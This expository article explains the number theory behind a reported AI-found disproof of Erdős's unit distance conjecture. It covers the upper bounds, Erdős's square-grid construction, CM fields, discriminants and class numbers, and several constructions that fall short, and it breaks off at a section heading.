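# The number-theoretic construction that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture

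## The unit distance problem and the number theory it needs

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than n. For eighty years nobody found an arrangement essentially better than his, a suitably scaled square grid. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal general-purpose reasoning models had disproved the conjecture. The new point sets come from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers and fractions. Outside mathematicians have checked the proof.

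### Counting unit distances

A unit distance pair is an unordered pair of points exactly distance 1 apart, and ν(n) is the largest number of such pairs among n points in the plane. The corners of an equilateral triangle of side 1 form three pairs, so ν(3) = 3. Adding a fourth point to form a second equilateral triangle on one side of the first gives five pairs. Six is impossible because no four points in the plane are all at distance 1 from one another, so ν(4) = 5. A regular hexagon of side 1 together with its centre has six pairs along the sides and six between the centre and the corners, which reaches the maximum for seven points, ν(7) = 12. MathWorld's *Erdős Unit Distance Problem* lists the exact values up to n = 21, where ν(21) = 57.

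The unit distance problem is about how often a single distance can repeat in a set of points. The choice of 1 as the distance doesn't matter, because scaling the set by 1/m turns every distance m into a unit distance.

If n points are spaced 1 apart along a line, n − 1 pairs are at unit distance. For large n, a square grid has about 2n such pairs and a triangular grid about 3n. Erdős got faster than linear growth by rescaling the square grid so that a distance occurring in many directions becomes 1. This gives n^(1+c/log log n) pairs for some constant c > 0.

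An upper bound follows from the fact that two different unit circles meet in at most two points. Call two points neighbours if they are distance 1 apart. The neighbours of a point lie on the unit circle around it, so any two points have at most two neighbours in common. Consider the triples made of a point z and two of its neighbours. There are n(n−1)/2 ways to choose the two neighbours and at most two possible z for each choice, so there are at most n(n−1) triples. A point with k neighbours is the z in k(k−1)/2 triples. If d is the average number of neighbours, there are at least n·d(d−1)/2 triples in total, because the sum is smallest when the neighbours are spread evenly. Hence d(d−1) ≤ 2(n−1), which keeps d below 1 + √(2n). The number of pairs at distance 1 is nd/2, so it is at most about 0.71·n^(3/2) + n/2. Erdős proved this bound of order n^(3/2) in 1946.

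Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent in 1984 by proving ν(n) = O(n^(4/3)), which means that ν(n) is at most a constant times n^(4/3). Later work has improved only the constant, and the public table *Erdős unit distance exponent* has just two entries for upper bounds, 3/2 and 4/3.

The exponent in the upper bound has long stayed at 4/3 because the known methods also apply to problems where 4/3 is the correct exponent. Pach, Raz and Solymosi, in *Erdős's Unit Distance Problem and Rigidity*, restate the problem in terms of incidences. If we draw a unit circle around every point, two points are at unit distance exactly when each lies on the other's circle. Up to a constant factor, ν(n) is then the largest number of incidences between n points and n unit circles. For n points and n straight lines, the corresponding maximum has order n^(4/3). All but one of the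 known methods for circles work equally well for lines, so they cannot give an exponent below 4/3. Nor can the remaining method, because it also covers families of curves for which the maximum has order n^(4/3).

Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) makes the same point with a parabola. Suppose two points count as a pair when the step from one to the other has the form (h, h²). A rectangular grid of width about n^(1/3) and height about n^(2/3) has n points, and about n^(1/3) such steps from a typical point stay inside the rectangle, which gives about n^(4/3) pairs. Any improvement for the circle must therefore use a property that the parabola lacks.

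### Two forms of the conjecture

Erdős's conjecture circulates in a strong and a weak form. The strong form is

ν(n) ≤ n^(1+C/log log n)

for some constant C and all sufficiently large n. If it were true, the square grid would be the best possible arrangement apart from the value of the constant. The weak form is

ν(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. In other words, for every ε > 0, however small, ν(n) stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. As Will Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) notes, Erdős sometimes conjectured only this much.

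Since C/log log n tends to 0, the strong form implies the weak one. The converse fails because a growth rate of n^(1+1/log log log n) would violate the strong form but not the weak one. The convergence is extremely slow. With C = 1, the extra exponent 1/log log n is still about 0.18 when n is 10^100 and about 0.13 when n is 10^1000. It would therefore be very hard to distinguish an extra exponent that tends to 0 from a small fixed one by experimenting with point sets of any practical size.

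### Why mathematicians believed it

Part of the reason was how mathematicians spent their time. Erdős returned to the problem repeatedly and always favoured the upper bound. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the disproof, describes the weak form as the common belief. In it, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, suggests that most human effort therefore went into proving the bound. Erdős did leave some room for doubt, since the $500 he offered in 1995 was for a proof or a disproof.

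Progress on a related problem gave further encouragement. Erdős had also asked for the smallest number of different distances that n points can determine. Since n points have n(n−1)/2 pairs, if no distance occurs more than ν(n) times, there must be at least n(n−1)/(2ν(n)) different distances. A proof of the unit distance conjecture would therefore have given a nearly optimal answer to the distinct distances problem. Larry Guth and Nets Katz then found such an answer directly, showing that there are always at least a constant times n/log n distinct distances. W. T. Gowers, who also co-wrote the companion paper, recalls thinking that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would probably follow. This was a natural guess, but the Guth–Katz bound does not imply the conjecture, because a set can have one distance that repeats very often and still have many different distances overall.

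More technical evidence came from other ways of measuring distance. A norm on the plane assigns a length to each vector. Its unit circle determines it and can be any closed convex curve symmetric about the origin. Some norms allow n²/4 unit distances among n points. For example, if the length of (x, y) is the larger of |x| and |y|, the unit circle is a square. When half of the points lie on a short vertical segment and the other half on a copy of it shifted one unit to the right, every point of one half is at distance 1 from every point of the other. If the unit circle contains no line segments, the bound O(n^(4/3)) holds again, and Pavel Valtr constructed a norm of this kind that attains it.

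Most norms behave differently from these examples. Jiří Matoušek proved in 2011 that for most norms on the plane the number of unit distances is O(n log n log log n). Here "most" means that the exceptions form a meagre set, a countable union of sets that are nowhere dense in the space of norms. In 2025, Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann sharpened the bound to (d/2)·n·log₂ n for most norms on d-dimensional space, which is n·log₂ n in the plane. Josef Greilhuber, Carl Schildkraut and Jonathan Tidor then showed that every norm allows nearly that many. Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, a formal statement of the disproof, gives these results as one reason the conjecture was widely believed.

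Some growth of this kind is unavoidable in any norm. We can choose k vectors of length 1 whose 2^k subset sums are all different. These sums are the corners of a k-dimensional cube flattened onto the plane. Each sum is at distance 1 from at least k others, because adding or removing any one of the vectors moves it by distance 1. The n = 2^k sums therefore give at least (n/2)·log₂ n pairs at distance 1.

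However, this evidence is weaker than it looks for the ordinary Euclidean distance. Erdős's grid already has far more than n·log₂ n unit distance pairs when n is large, so the Euclidean norm must be one of the exceptions. A theorem about typical norms could suggest by analogy that repeated distances are rare, but it doesn't limit the number of unit distances for an exceptional norm. Alon and colleagues remark that generic norms behave rather differently from the Euclidean one. One special feature of the Euclidean unit circle is that, if we treat points of the plane as complex numbers, the product of two points on the circle is also on the circle. Number theory enters the problem through this multiplicative structure, which a typical convex curve lacks.

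### What OpenAI proved

The main theorem of OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* is short:

There is a fixed δ > 0 such that ν(n) ≥ n^(1+δ) for infinitely many n.

The exponent gain δ stays fixed along an infinite sequence of point sets, whereas the extra exponent c/log log n in Erdős's construction shrinks towards 0 as the grid grows. Infinitely many n are enough to disprove both forms of the conjecture, since each makes a claim about all large n. OpenAI had given its model the strong form, and the theorem refutes the weak form too. The first proof gave no value for δ, but Sawin soon obtained an exponent of 1.014. The true growth rate is unknown, and the upper bound n^(4/3) has not changed.

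The theorem also disproves a related conjecture that Erdős and Peter Fishburn made in 1997. They considered sets of n points in which every point x has at least k other points at one common distance, which may depend on x, and predicted that k is at most n^(o(1)). In OpenAI's sets, the average number of unit-distance neighbours is at least a fixed positive power of n. Repeatedly discarding points with fewer than half this average leaves a non-empty set in which every point has at least half the original average. The prediction therefore fails even when the distance is the same for every point.

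### Number fields, their integers and their embeddings

Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, the complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole numbers. OpenAI's point sets come from larger number systems of the same kind. Describing these sets requires about a dozen notions from algebraic number theory, all of which make sense in very small examples.

A *number field* consists of all the numbers that can be made from the rational numbers Q and a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Starting with i, a root of x² + 1, gives Q(i), the numbers a + bi with a and b rational. Starting with √2 gives Q(√2), the numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. Dividing one of these numbers by another that isn't zero gives a number of the same form, so 1/(1 + √2), for example, equals √2 − 1.

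The *degree* of a number field is its dimension over Q, the number of rational coordinates needed to specify an element. Both examples have degree 2. The field Q(i, √2) has degree 4, since its elements have the form a + bi + c√2 + di√2.

The *ring of integers* O_K of a number field K consists of the elements of K that are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. These elements play the role of whole numbers in K. In Q(i) they are the Gaussian integers, and in Q(√2) they are the numbers a + b√2 with a and b whole. The number (3+4i)/5 is not an integer of Q(i), because the lowest-degree polynomial with rational coefficients and leading coefficient 1 that has it as a root is x² − (6/5)x + 1, and 6/5 is not whole. An element written with a denominator can still be an integer. For example, (√2 + i√2)/2 is an integer of Q(i, √2) because it is a root of x⁴ +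 1.

An *embedding* of a number field assigns a real or complex number to each element in a way that respects addition and multiplication. The field Q(√2) has two embeddings. One sends a + b√2 to itself, and the other sends it to a − b√2, which works because −√2 also squares to 2. In general, the number of embeddings equals the degree of the field. The same element can have very different values under different embeddings. For example, 1 − √2 is about −0.41 under the first embedding of Q(√2) and about 2.41 under the second.

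The *norm* of an element is the product of its values under all the embeddings. For 1 − √2 it is (1 − √2)(1 + √2) = −1. The norm of a nonzero element of O_K is always a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. A nonzero element of O_K can therefore be tiny in some embeddings but not in all of them.

A number field is *totally real* if all of its embeddings are real, as with Q(√2). The field Q(i) has no real embedding, since no real number has square −1. Some fields have both real and complex embeddings. For example, the field generated by the cube root of 2 has one real embedding and two complex ones, because x³ − 2 has one real root and two complex roots.

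### Prime ideals, splitting and the class number

Every whole number greater than 1 factors into primes in only one way, but the integers of a number field can lack this property. In Q(√−5), the number 6 equals both 2·3 and (1+√−5)(1−√−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. Number theorists restore unique factorisation by factoring ideals instead of numbers. An *ideal* is a set of elements of O_K that is closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in O_K. The multiples of a single element form a *principal* ideal. For example, the multiples of 2 + i in the Gaussian integers form the principal ideal (2+i). A *prime ideal* is a nonzero ideal, smaller than the whole ring, that contains a product only when it contains one of the factors. Every nonzero ideal is a product of prime ideals in exactly one way, apart from their order. The *norm* of a nonzero ideal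 is the number of remainder classes in O_K modulo that ideal; for (2+i), it is 5.

An ordinary prime number may stop being prime in a larger field, and it can do so in several ways. In Q(i):

- The prime 5 splits, because 5 = (2+i)(2−i) and the two factors generate different prime ideals.
- The prime 3 remains prime.
- The prime 2 *ramifies*: the ideal (2) is the square of (1+i), so a prime ideal occurs in it more than once.

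The roots of x² + 1 modulo a prime determine how that prime behaves in Q(i). Modulo 5 there are two different roots, 2 and 3, so 5 splits. Modulo 3 there are none, so 3 stays prime. Modulo 2 there is a double root, 1, so 2 ramifies. An odd prime splits in Q(i) exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For Q(√2) the polynomial is x² − 2. There 7 splits as (3+√2)(3−√2), 3 stays prime, and 2 ramifies because it is the square of √2.

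A prime number *splits completely* in a field if it factors into as many distinct prime ideals as the field's degree allows. For example, 17 splits completely in Q(√2), where it equals (5+2√2)(5−2√2). Because 17 also leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, each of these factors splits again when i is added to the field, so 17 factors into four prime ideals in Q(i, √2). Conjugation, which swaps i and −i, groups the four into two pairs. OpenAI's construction uses the same kind of splitting in fields of larger degree. If L is a totally real field of degree f, and q is a prime that splits completely in L and leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, then q factors into f conjugate pairs of prime ideals in L(i). A fixed prime q that splits completely in fields L of increasing degree therefore gives more and more pairs.

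The drawback of factoring ideals is that an ideal need not be principal, that is, generated by a single element. In Q(√−5), the numbers 2 and 1 + √−5 generate an ideal of norm 2. If a single element a + b√−5 generated this ideal, its norm a² + 5b² would equal 2, which is impossible for integers a and b. Two ideals belong to the same *ideal class* if multiplication by an element of the field turns one into the other, and the *class number* h(K) counts the classes. Class number 1 means that every ideal is principal, as in Q(i) and Q(√2). The class number of Q(√−5) is 2. The construction first produces ideals and then has to turn them into elements of the field, and it loses more in that second step when the class number is large.

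### Discriminants

The *discriminant* of a number field measures how thinly its integers are spread. It is the square of the determinant of a table that lists the value of each element of a basis of the ring of integers in each embedding. For Q(√2) with the basis 1, √2, the rows are (1, √2) and (1, −√2), so the determinant is −2√2 and the discriminant is 8. For Q(i) with the basis 1, i, the rows are (1, i) and (1, −i), so the determinant is −2i and the discriminant is −4. Plotting each integer of Q(√2) as the point whose coordinates are its values in the two embeddings gives a slanted grid whose cells have area √8, the square root of the discriminant. The primes that ramify in a field are exactly those that divide its discriminant.

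Discriminants tend to grow very fast with the degree, so mathematicians compare fields of different degrees using the *root discriminant*, the absolute value of the discriminant raised to the power 1/degree. Five small fields show how it behaves.

| Field | Degree | Embeddings | Absolute discriminant | Root discriminant | Class number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(i) | 2 | 2 complex | 4 | 2 | 1 |
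| Q(√2) | 2 | 2 real | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Q(√−5) | 2 | 2 complex | 20 | 4.47 | 2 |
| Q(i, √2) | 4 | 4 complex | 256 | 4 | 1 |
| Q(i, √5) | 4 | 4 complex | 400 | 4.47 | 1 |

The field Q(i, √5) contains Q(√−5) and has twice its degree but the same root discriminant, because the step from Q(√−5) to Q(i, √5) is *unramified*, meaning that no prime ideal of the smaller field acquires a repeated factor in the larger one. (When the smaller field has real embeddings, the full definition also requires that they stay real.) Unramified steps never change the root discriminant. OpenAI's proof relies on this to obtain fields of ever higher degree whose root discriminants stay below a fixed bound. The final step, from a totally real field L to L(i), can at most double the root discriminant, so the root discriminants remain bounded.

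The root discriminant also controls the class number. Hermann Minkowski proved that every ideal class contains an ideal of norm at most some bound, which depends on the discriminant. For Q(√−5) the bound is about 2.85. The only ideals with norm at most 2.85 are the whole ring and the ideal of norm 2, so there are at most two classes. The same reasoning in high degree shows that if the root discriminant stays bounded, the class number grows at most exponentially in the degree, which is the estimate OpenAI uses. The number of ideals available from the split primes also grows exponentially in the degree, and its base can be larger, so it can outgrow the class number.

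### CM fields and numbers of absolute value 1

A *CM field* is a totally real field L enlarged by the square root of an element of L that is negative in every embedding of L. The element −1 qualifies, so L(i) is a CM field for every totally real L. For example, L = Q gives Q(i), and L = Q(√2) gives Q(i, √2). CM stands for complex multiplication, a theory of elliptic curves in which these fields first arose.

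Every element of K = L(i) has the form x = a + bi with a and b in L, and the conjugation c of K sends x to a − bi. An element u of K is called a *norm-one element* if u·c(u) = 1. For example, (3+4i)/5 is a norm-one element of Q(i), since (3+4i)(3−4i) = 25.

If an element of a CM field has absolute value 1 in one embedding, it has absolute value 1 in all of them. Most number fields lack this property.

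1. Let σ be any embedding of K. It sends a and b to real numbers, because L is totally real, and it sends i to i or −i. So σ(a − bi) is the complex conjugate of σ(a + bi). In other words, c becomes ordinary complex conjugation whichever embedding one uses.
2. The square of the absolute value of σ(u) is σ(u) times its complex conjugate, which by the first step equals σ(u)·σ(c(u)) = σ(u·c(u)). Suppose that |σ(u)| = 1 for one particular σ. Then σ(u·c(u)) = 1. An embedding never sends two different elements to the same number, and it sends 1 to 1, so u·c(u) = 1 already holds inside K.
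3. For any other embedding τ, the same calculation gives |τ(u)|² = τ(u·c(u)) = τ(1) = 1.

The prime 17 provides an example in Q(i, √2). Put α = (1+√2) + i√2. Then α·c(α) = (1+√2)² + 2 = 5 + 2√2, one of the two factors of 17 in Q(√2). The quotient u = α/c(α) is a norm-one element, equal to

u = (1 + 2√2 + (4 + 2√2)i) / (5 + 2√2).

If √2 denotes the positive root, this number is about 0.489 + 0.872i, which lies on the unit circle at an angle of roughly 61 degrees. Replacing √2 by −√2 gives about −0.842 + 0.540i, also on the unit circle, at roughly 147 degrees. Changing the embedding changes the angle but keeps the absolute value at 1.

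Outside CM fields this can fail. Let θ be i times the positive fourth root of 2, so that θ² = −√2. The field Q(θ) is not a CM field, because θ² is negative but becomes positive when √2 is replaced by −√2. The complex conjugate of θ is −θ, so (1+θ)/(1−θ) has absolute value 1. Another embedding of Q(θ) sends θ to the positive fourth root of 2, about 1.19, and sends (1+θ)/(1−θ) to about −11.6.

OpenAI's construction treats an element of K as a point in f complex dimensions, with one coordinate for each conjugate pair of embeddings. Adding a norm-one element to a point changes each coordinate by a complex number of absolute value 1. Adding an element like (1+θ)/(1−θ) could change one coordinate by that amount but move another far outside a bounded region.

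### The order of the proof

The proof begins with prime numbers that split completely and uses their conjugate pairs of prime ideals to build many norm-one elements, all with the same bounded denominator. The integers of K, divided by that denominator, form a lattice, or regular grid of points, in f complex dimensions. Each of these norm-one elements is a step from one lattice point to another. A bounded piece of a shifted copy of the lattice contains many pairs of points that differ by such a step, and projecting the piece to a single complex coordinate turns each of these pairs into a unit distance pair in the plane. The proof then needs fields whose degree f grows without limit while the same primes keep splitting completely and the root discriminant stays bounded, so that the number of steps available from each point grows as a fixed power of the number of points.

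## Erdős's square grid and extensions that gain no more

Erdős's construction shrinks a square grid until a step that occurs in many directions has length 1.

### Sums of two squares

The square grid consists of the n = m² points (x, y) with x and y whole numbers from 1 to m. A step (a, b) between two points has length √(a² + b²), so shrinking the grid by a factor of √k gives every step with a² + b² = k length 1. For k = 25 there are 12 such steps: (±5, 0), (0, ±5), (±3, ±4) and (±4, ±3). For k = 65 there are 16, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum allows both orders and all choices of sign.

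The step (a, b) joins (m − |a|)(m − |b|) pairs of grid points. This number falls as |a| and |b| grow, because more steps from points near the edge land outside the grid. The *Understanding AI* newsletter article "OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths" gives the example of a 16 by 16 grid, where k = 65 has more steps than k = 25 but produces fewer unit distance pairs (912 compared with 976).

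We can use Gaussian integers to count the steps (a, b) with a² + b² = k. If we write the step (a, b) as a + bi, then a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi). A prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 factors as π·π̄, where π̄ is the complex conjugate of π. Let k be a product of t distinct primes of this kind. By unique factorization, a Gaussian integer a + bi with a² + b² = k contains exactly one of π and π̄ for each of the t primes. This gives 2^t choices, and multiplying by 1, i, −1 and −i gives four steps for each choice. So k is a sum of two squares in 4·2^t ways, counting different orders and signs separately.

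Repeating a prime adds fewer choices than including a new one. If p occurs e times in k, it gives e + 1 choices, because anywhere from 0 to e of the factors can be π and the rest are π̄. For example, 25 = 5² gives 4·3 = 12 steps.

The number 1105 = 5·13·17 has three suitable primes, so it should give 4·2³ = 32 steps. They come from four sums:

1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24².

On a 1000 by 1000 grid, the step (4, 33) joins 996·967 pairs. The steps (33, 4), (4, −33) and (33, −4) join equally many, and the four opposite steps join the same pairs again. Adding up the four sums gives

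4·(996·967 + 991·968 + 988·969 + 977·976) = 15,333,376

unit distance pairs, about 15 per point. Without edges it would be 16 per point, half the number of steps. The same calculation for other values of k on this grid shows what each further prime does.

| k | Steps of length √k | √k | Unit distance pairs | Pairs per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1,998,000 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.2 | 3,988,008 | 3.99 |
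| 5·13 = 65 | 16 | 8.1 | 7,920,144 | 7.92 |
| 5·13·17 = 1105 | 32 | 33.2 | 15,333,376 | 15.33 |
| 5·13·17·29 = 32,045 | 64 | 179.0 | 25,063,376 | 25.06 |
| 5·13·17·29·37 = 1,185,665 | 128 | 1088.9 | 1,096,384 | 1.10 |

With up to three primes, we lose few pairs at the edges of the grid, and each new prime nearly doubles the number of pairs. For k = 32,045, we lose 22% of the pairs at the edges. For k = 1,185,665, the steps are longer than the side of the grid. Half of them don't fit at all, and the rest connect only small regions near opposite edges or corners, so we get fewer pairs than with spacing 1. To use more primes, we need a larger grid.

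### The exponent and why it fades

For a large m by m grid, let k be the product of the first t primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, where t is as large as possible subject to 2√k ≤ m. The proof of the bound then has four steps, in which log is the natural logarithm.

1. No step is longer than m/2, so each one joins at least (m/2)² = n/4 pairs. There are 4·2^t steps, and opposite steps join the same pairs. The total is therefore at least ½·4·2^t·n/4 = ½·n·2^t.
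2. About half of all primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, so the t-th of them is roughly 2t log t. Its logarithm is close to log t. Adding up t such logarithms shows that log k grows like t log t.
3. Since k is the largest product that fits, log n and log k differ by very little in proportion. Hence log n also grows like t log t, log log n grows like log t, and t grows like log n/log log n.
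4. Therefore 2^t = e^(t log 2) = n^((log 2+o(1))/log log n).

This gives

ν(n) ≥ n^(1+(log 2+o(1))/log log n),

which is Erdős's lower bound with its constant worked out. Although the extra exponent tends to 0, the average number of neighbours grows without limit and eventually exceeds every fixed power of log n. It stays below every fixed positive power of n, however, so it does not contradict the weak form of the conjecture.

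The exponent shrinks because each new prime requires a larger increase in points than the one before. A new prime p doubles the number of steps but multiplies k, and with it the number of points needed, by p. If every prime doubled the steps for only a fivefold increase in points, as 5 does, the extra exponent would be log 2/log 5, about 0.43. With a 13-fold increase it would be 0.27, with a 101-fold increase about 0.15, and with a roughly millionfold increase only 0.05. The grid soon runs out of small primes because each one doubles the number of choices only once. A second factor of 5 raises the number from 2 to 3, and a third raises it from 3 to 4.

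No other choice of k does better, because 4·k^((log 2+o(1))/log log k) is the largest number of ways in which any k can be a sum of two squares. Combining separate copies of a grid doesn't help either, because it adds points without raising the average number of neighbours. Replacing every point by a small cluster doesn't turn each unit distance into many, because two points in the plane have at most two common neighbours.

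Adding shifted copies of a grid does not change the rate either. The unit distances between a grid and its shifted copy correspond to grid points on a circle whose centre may not be a grid point. If such a circle passes through three grid points, its centre has rational coordinates, with denominators at most a fixed power of the radius. Clearing the denominators reduces the problem to one about sums of two squares, with numbers only polynomially larger.

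### Unit vectors as ratios

Dividing the grid by √k makes every chosen step a unit vector, but √k is usually irrational, so the shrunken points no longer lie in Q(i). Dividing instead by a Gaussian integer of absolute value √k keeps the points in Q(i). It shrinks the grid by the same factor and also rotates it, but the rotation doesn't change the distances.

For k = 5, we can divide by 2 − i. The step 2 − i becomes 1, and the step 2 + i becomes

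(2+i)/(2−i) = (2+i)²/5 = (3+4i)/5.

For k = 1105, the divisor (2−i)(3−2i)(4−i) has absolute value √1105. The 32 steps then become products of any selection from

(2+i)/(2−i) = (3+4i)/5, (3+2i)/(3−2i) = (5+12i)/13, (4+i)/(4−i) = (15+8i)/17,

multiplied by 1, i, −1 or −i. There are eight selections, counting the empty one, and four multipliers for each. All 32 numbers are norm-one elements of Q(i), the kind of element that larger CM fields will also have to supply. The points themselves are Gaussian integers divided by one common denominator.

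In this form, the grid is a case of a more general construction. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin looks for many elements x of a CM field that have the same product x·c(x) in its smaller, totally real subfield. The subfield contains fewer possible values, so repeated products are likely. Elements with the same product have equal squared lengths, so dividing them all by the same number turns them into unit vectors. Erdős's argument is the case in which the CM field is Q(i) and the subfield is Q.

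The grid's advantage is that all its unit vectors belong to one additive group with two generators. The *rank* of such a group is the number of independent generators. In a group of rank r, letting each generator's coefficient range over M values gives about M^r points. For this set to have many unit distances, many unit vectors must have coefficients much smaller than M, so that adding one of them keeps most of the points inside the set.

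### Other collections of unit vectors

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of the reasoning that led the model to its disproof, describes several simpler sources of unit vectors that fall short for different reasons.

The simplest source is a set of d unit vectors in general position. Their 2^d subset sums form the flattened cube described earlier, with ½·n·log₂ n unit distance pairs. Since the vectors have no additive relations, each new direction doubles the number of points but adds only one neighbour per point. For d = 20, the cube has slightly more than a million points and 10 pairs per point, compared with 25 for the million-point grid with k = 32,045. Using each vector up to M − 1 times gives M^d points and d(1 − 1/M) pairs per point. For a given number of points, this is largest at M = 2, which is the cube.

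Roots of unity do have additive relations. The N-th roots of unity are the N complex numbers whose N-th power is 1, and they all lie on the unit circle. The additive group they generate has rank φ(N), the number of whole numbers from 1 to N that share no factor with N except 1. For N = 30 the rank is 8, so 30 unit vectors fit in a group with 8 generators. But the ratio N/φ(N) grows at most like log log N. A box with two values for each coefficient has 2^φ(N) points, so the number of neighbours is at most of order log n·log log log n, which is barely better than the cube.

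Another idea is to use the powers of a single number, such as (3+4i)/5. This number is not a root of unity, so its powers are infinitely many different unit vectors, all in Q(i). But the e-th power has denominator 5^e. The lattice of Gaussian integers divided by 5^e contains exactly 4(2e+1) unit vectors, and a patch a few units wide has 25^e points, up to a constant factor. The number of unit-distance neighbours per point therefore grows only like log n. This construction is a rescaled square grid that uses higher powers of the prime 5 instead of more primes.

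The powers of some algebraic numbers all lie in one additive group of finite rank, without denominators. The polynomial x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 has two real roots, about 1.722 and 0.581, and two complex roots on the unit circle. Let α be one of the complex roots. Its powers are distinct unit vectors, and they all belong to the group generated by 1, α, α² and α³. However, another embedding sends α^e to about 1.722^e. A window that allows α^e as a step must be at least that wide in the corresponding coordinate, so the number of points grows exponentially in e while the number of steps grows only linearly.

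An algebraic number of high degree could have its other conjugates much closer to 1 in absolute value, but Dobrowolski-type lower bounds limit how close. For an algebraic integer of degree d that is not a root of unity, the logarithm of the largest absolute value among its conjugates is at least about 1/d, up to powers of log d. One such number therefore gives at most about log n directions, times a power of log d.

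### Units and the need for denominators

Several independent numbers of this kind would help, because their products give many more directions. A natural place to look is among the *units* of a number field, the integers of the field whose inverses are also integers of the field. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved that every unit is a root of unity times a product of powers of r₁ + r₂ − 1 independent units, where r₁ is the number of real embeddings of the field and r₂ is the number of pairs of complex ones.

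If K is a CM field over a totally real field L of degree f, then L has f real embeddings and K has f pairs of complex embeddings, so both have f − 1 independent units. K therefore has no additional independent units that could generate infinitely many elements of absolute value 1.

A direct argument also works, and it applies to every element of O_K. Suppose x is in O_K and has absolute value 1 in one embedding. Since K is a CM field, x has absolute value 1 in all 2f embeddings. So x is a root of a polynomial of degree 2f with leading coefficient 1 and integer coefficients, whose absolute values are at most a bound that depends only on f. There are finitely many such polynomials, and therefore finitely many such x. Every power of x has the same property, so two different powers must be equal, which makes x a root of unity.

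In Q(i, √2) the calculation is short. Write x = a + b√2 + (c + d√2)i with rational a, b, c and d. The condition |x|² = 1 looks like one equation, but comparing the parts with and without √2 turns it into two:

a² + c² + 2(b² + d²) = 1 and ab + cd = 0.

In the ring of integers, the only solutions are the eighth roots of unity, which are ±1, ±i and the four numbers (±√2 ± i√2)/2. A naive count would suggest far more, since one equation in four whole-number variables of size up to M might have about M² solutions. With n = M⁴ points, this would give about n^(3/2) unit distance pairs and contradict the upper bound O(n^(4/3)).

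Fields that are not CM can have more units of absolute value 1. Let L be totally real of degree f, and let K be a quadratic extension of L that becomes complex over just one of L's real embeddings. Then K has 2(f − 1) real embeddings and one complex pair, so it has 2f − 2 independent units, while L has f − 1. K therefore has f − 1 independent units whose relative norm to L is 1, and all of them have absolute value 1 in the complex embedding. The root α above is an example with f = 2 and L = Q(√13).

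The other embeddings again limit the gain. In a fixed field, the logarithm of the window size grows in proportion to the largest exponent allowed in the products, so there are about (log n)^(f−1) directions. This is fewer than Erdős's grid provides once n is large. If f grows, the outcome depends on the sizes of the independent units. According to OpenAI's summary of the reasoning, the advantage disappears if the units' logarithms grow like a power of the degree.

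The finiteness result for CM fields does not apply to the grid's unit vectors because they have denominators, as in (3+4i)/5. A construction in a larger CM field also needs unit vectors with denominators, and many of them must share the same denominator.

### A larger field with a growing radius

The most direct generalisation replaces Q(i) with a larger, fixed CM field K and takes more and more of its integers. When K has degree greater than 2, the images of its integers are dense in the plane and a disc contains infinitely many of them, so the construction must bound their values in all embeddings at once. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin calculates what this approach gives.

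Let L be the totally real subfield of K, of degree f. For a large number X, let S be the set of prime ideals of L that have norm below X and split in K. Each ideal in S becomes a conjugate pair in K, and there are 2^#S ways to choose one ideal from each pair, where #S is the number of ideals in S. Passing from these ideals to elements reduces the count by a factor that depends on the class group and is constant because K is fixed. This leaves about 2^#S elements x of K with the same product x·c(x), and dividing them by their common length gives unit vectors.

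To contain these elements, the window needs a radius of about Π^(1/(2f)) in each of the f complex coordinates, where Π is the product of the norms of all ideals in S. The area of a disc grows with the square of its radius, so each coordinate contributes a factor of Π^(1/f), and the window contains about Π points.

The number of prime ideals of L with norm below X grows like X/log X, whatever the field. Half of them split in K. Hence

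#S = (1+o(1))·X/(2 log X) and Π = e^((1/2+o(1))X).

The second formula follows because the logarithms of the norms of all prime ideals below X add up to about X, and the ideals in S account for half of that. (The printed version has e^((1+o(1))X), which would wrongly halve the constant in the result.) Since n is about Π, log n grows like X/2 and log log n grows like log X. Therefore #S grows like log n/log log n, and

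2^#S = n^((log 2+o(1))/log log n).

This is Erdős's rate, with the same constant log 2, and it does not depend on the degree f. Tao likewise finds in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* that rings of integers of bounded degree recover Erdős's bound with a constant no larger than log 2.

A prime that splits completely provides several prime ideals of the same small norm, but in a fixed field other primes cancel this advantage. Take L = Q(√2) and K = Q(i, √2). The prime 17 splits completely in K, so it gives two usable prime ideals of L of norm 17. But 5 stays prime in L, which raises its norm to 25, and 7 splits in L into two ideals that are unusable because they do not split in K. L has 12 usable prime ideals of norm below 100, while the ordinary grid has 11 usable primes below 100, from 5 to 97. The product of the norms is about e^45 for L and e^39 for the grid, so L is slightly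 less efficient over this range.

Finer estimates do not identify a better field. The largest corrections to the count of prime ideals come from the zeros of the Dedekind zeta function, the number-field analogue of the Riemann zeta function. These corrections have size about √X and oscillate as X grows, so one field can do better than another for some X and worse for others. Sawin concludes that the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields, which likely made the successful construction harder to find.

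Jacob Tsimerman, another co-author of the companion paper, had tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of fields of bounded degree but made no progress. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" because so many quantities then change together.

### Fixing the primes and letting the degree grow

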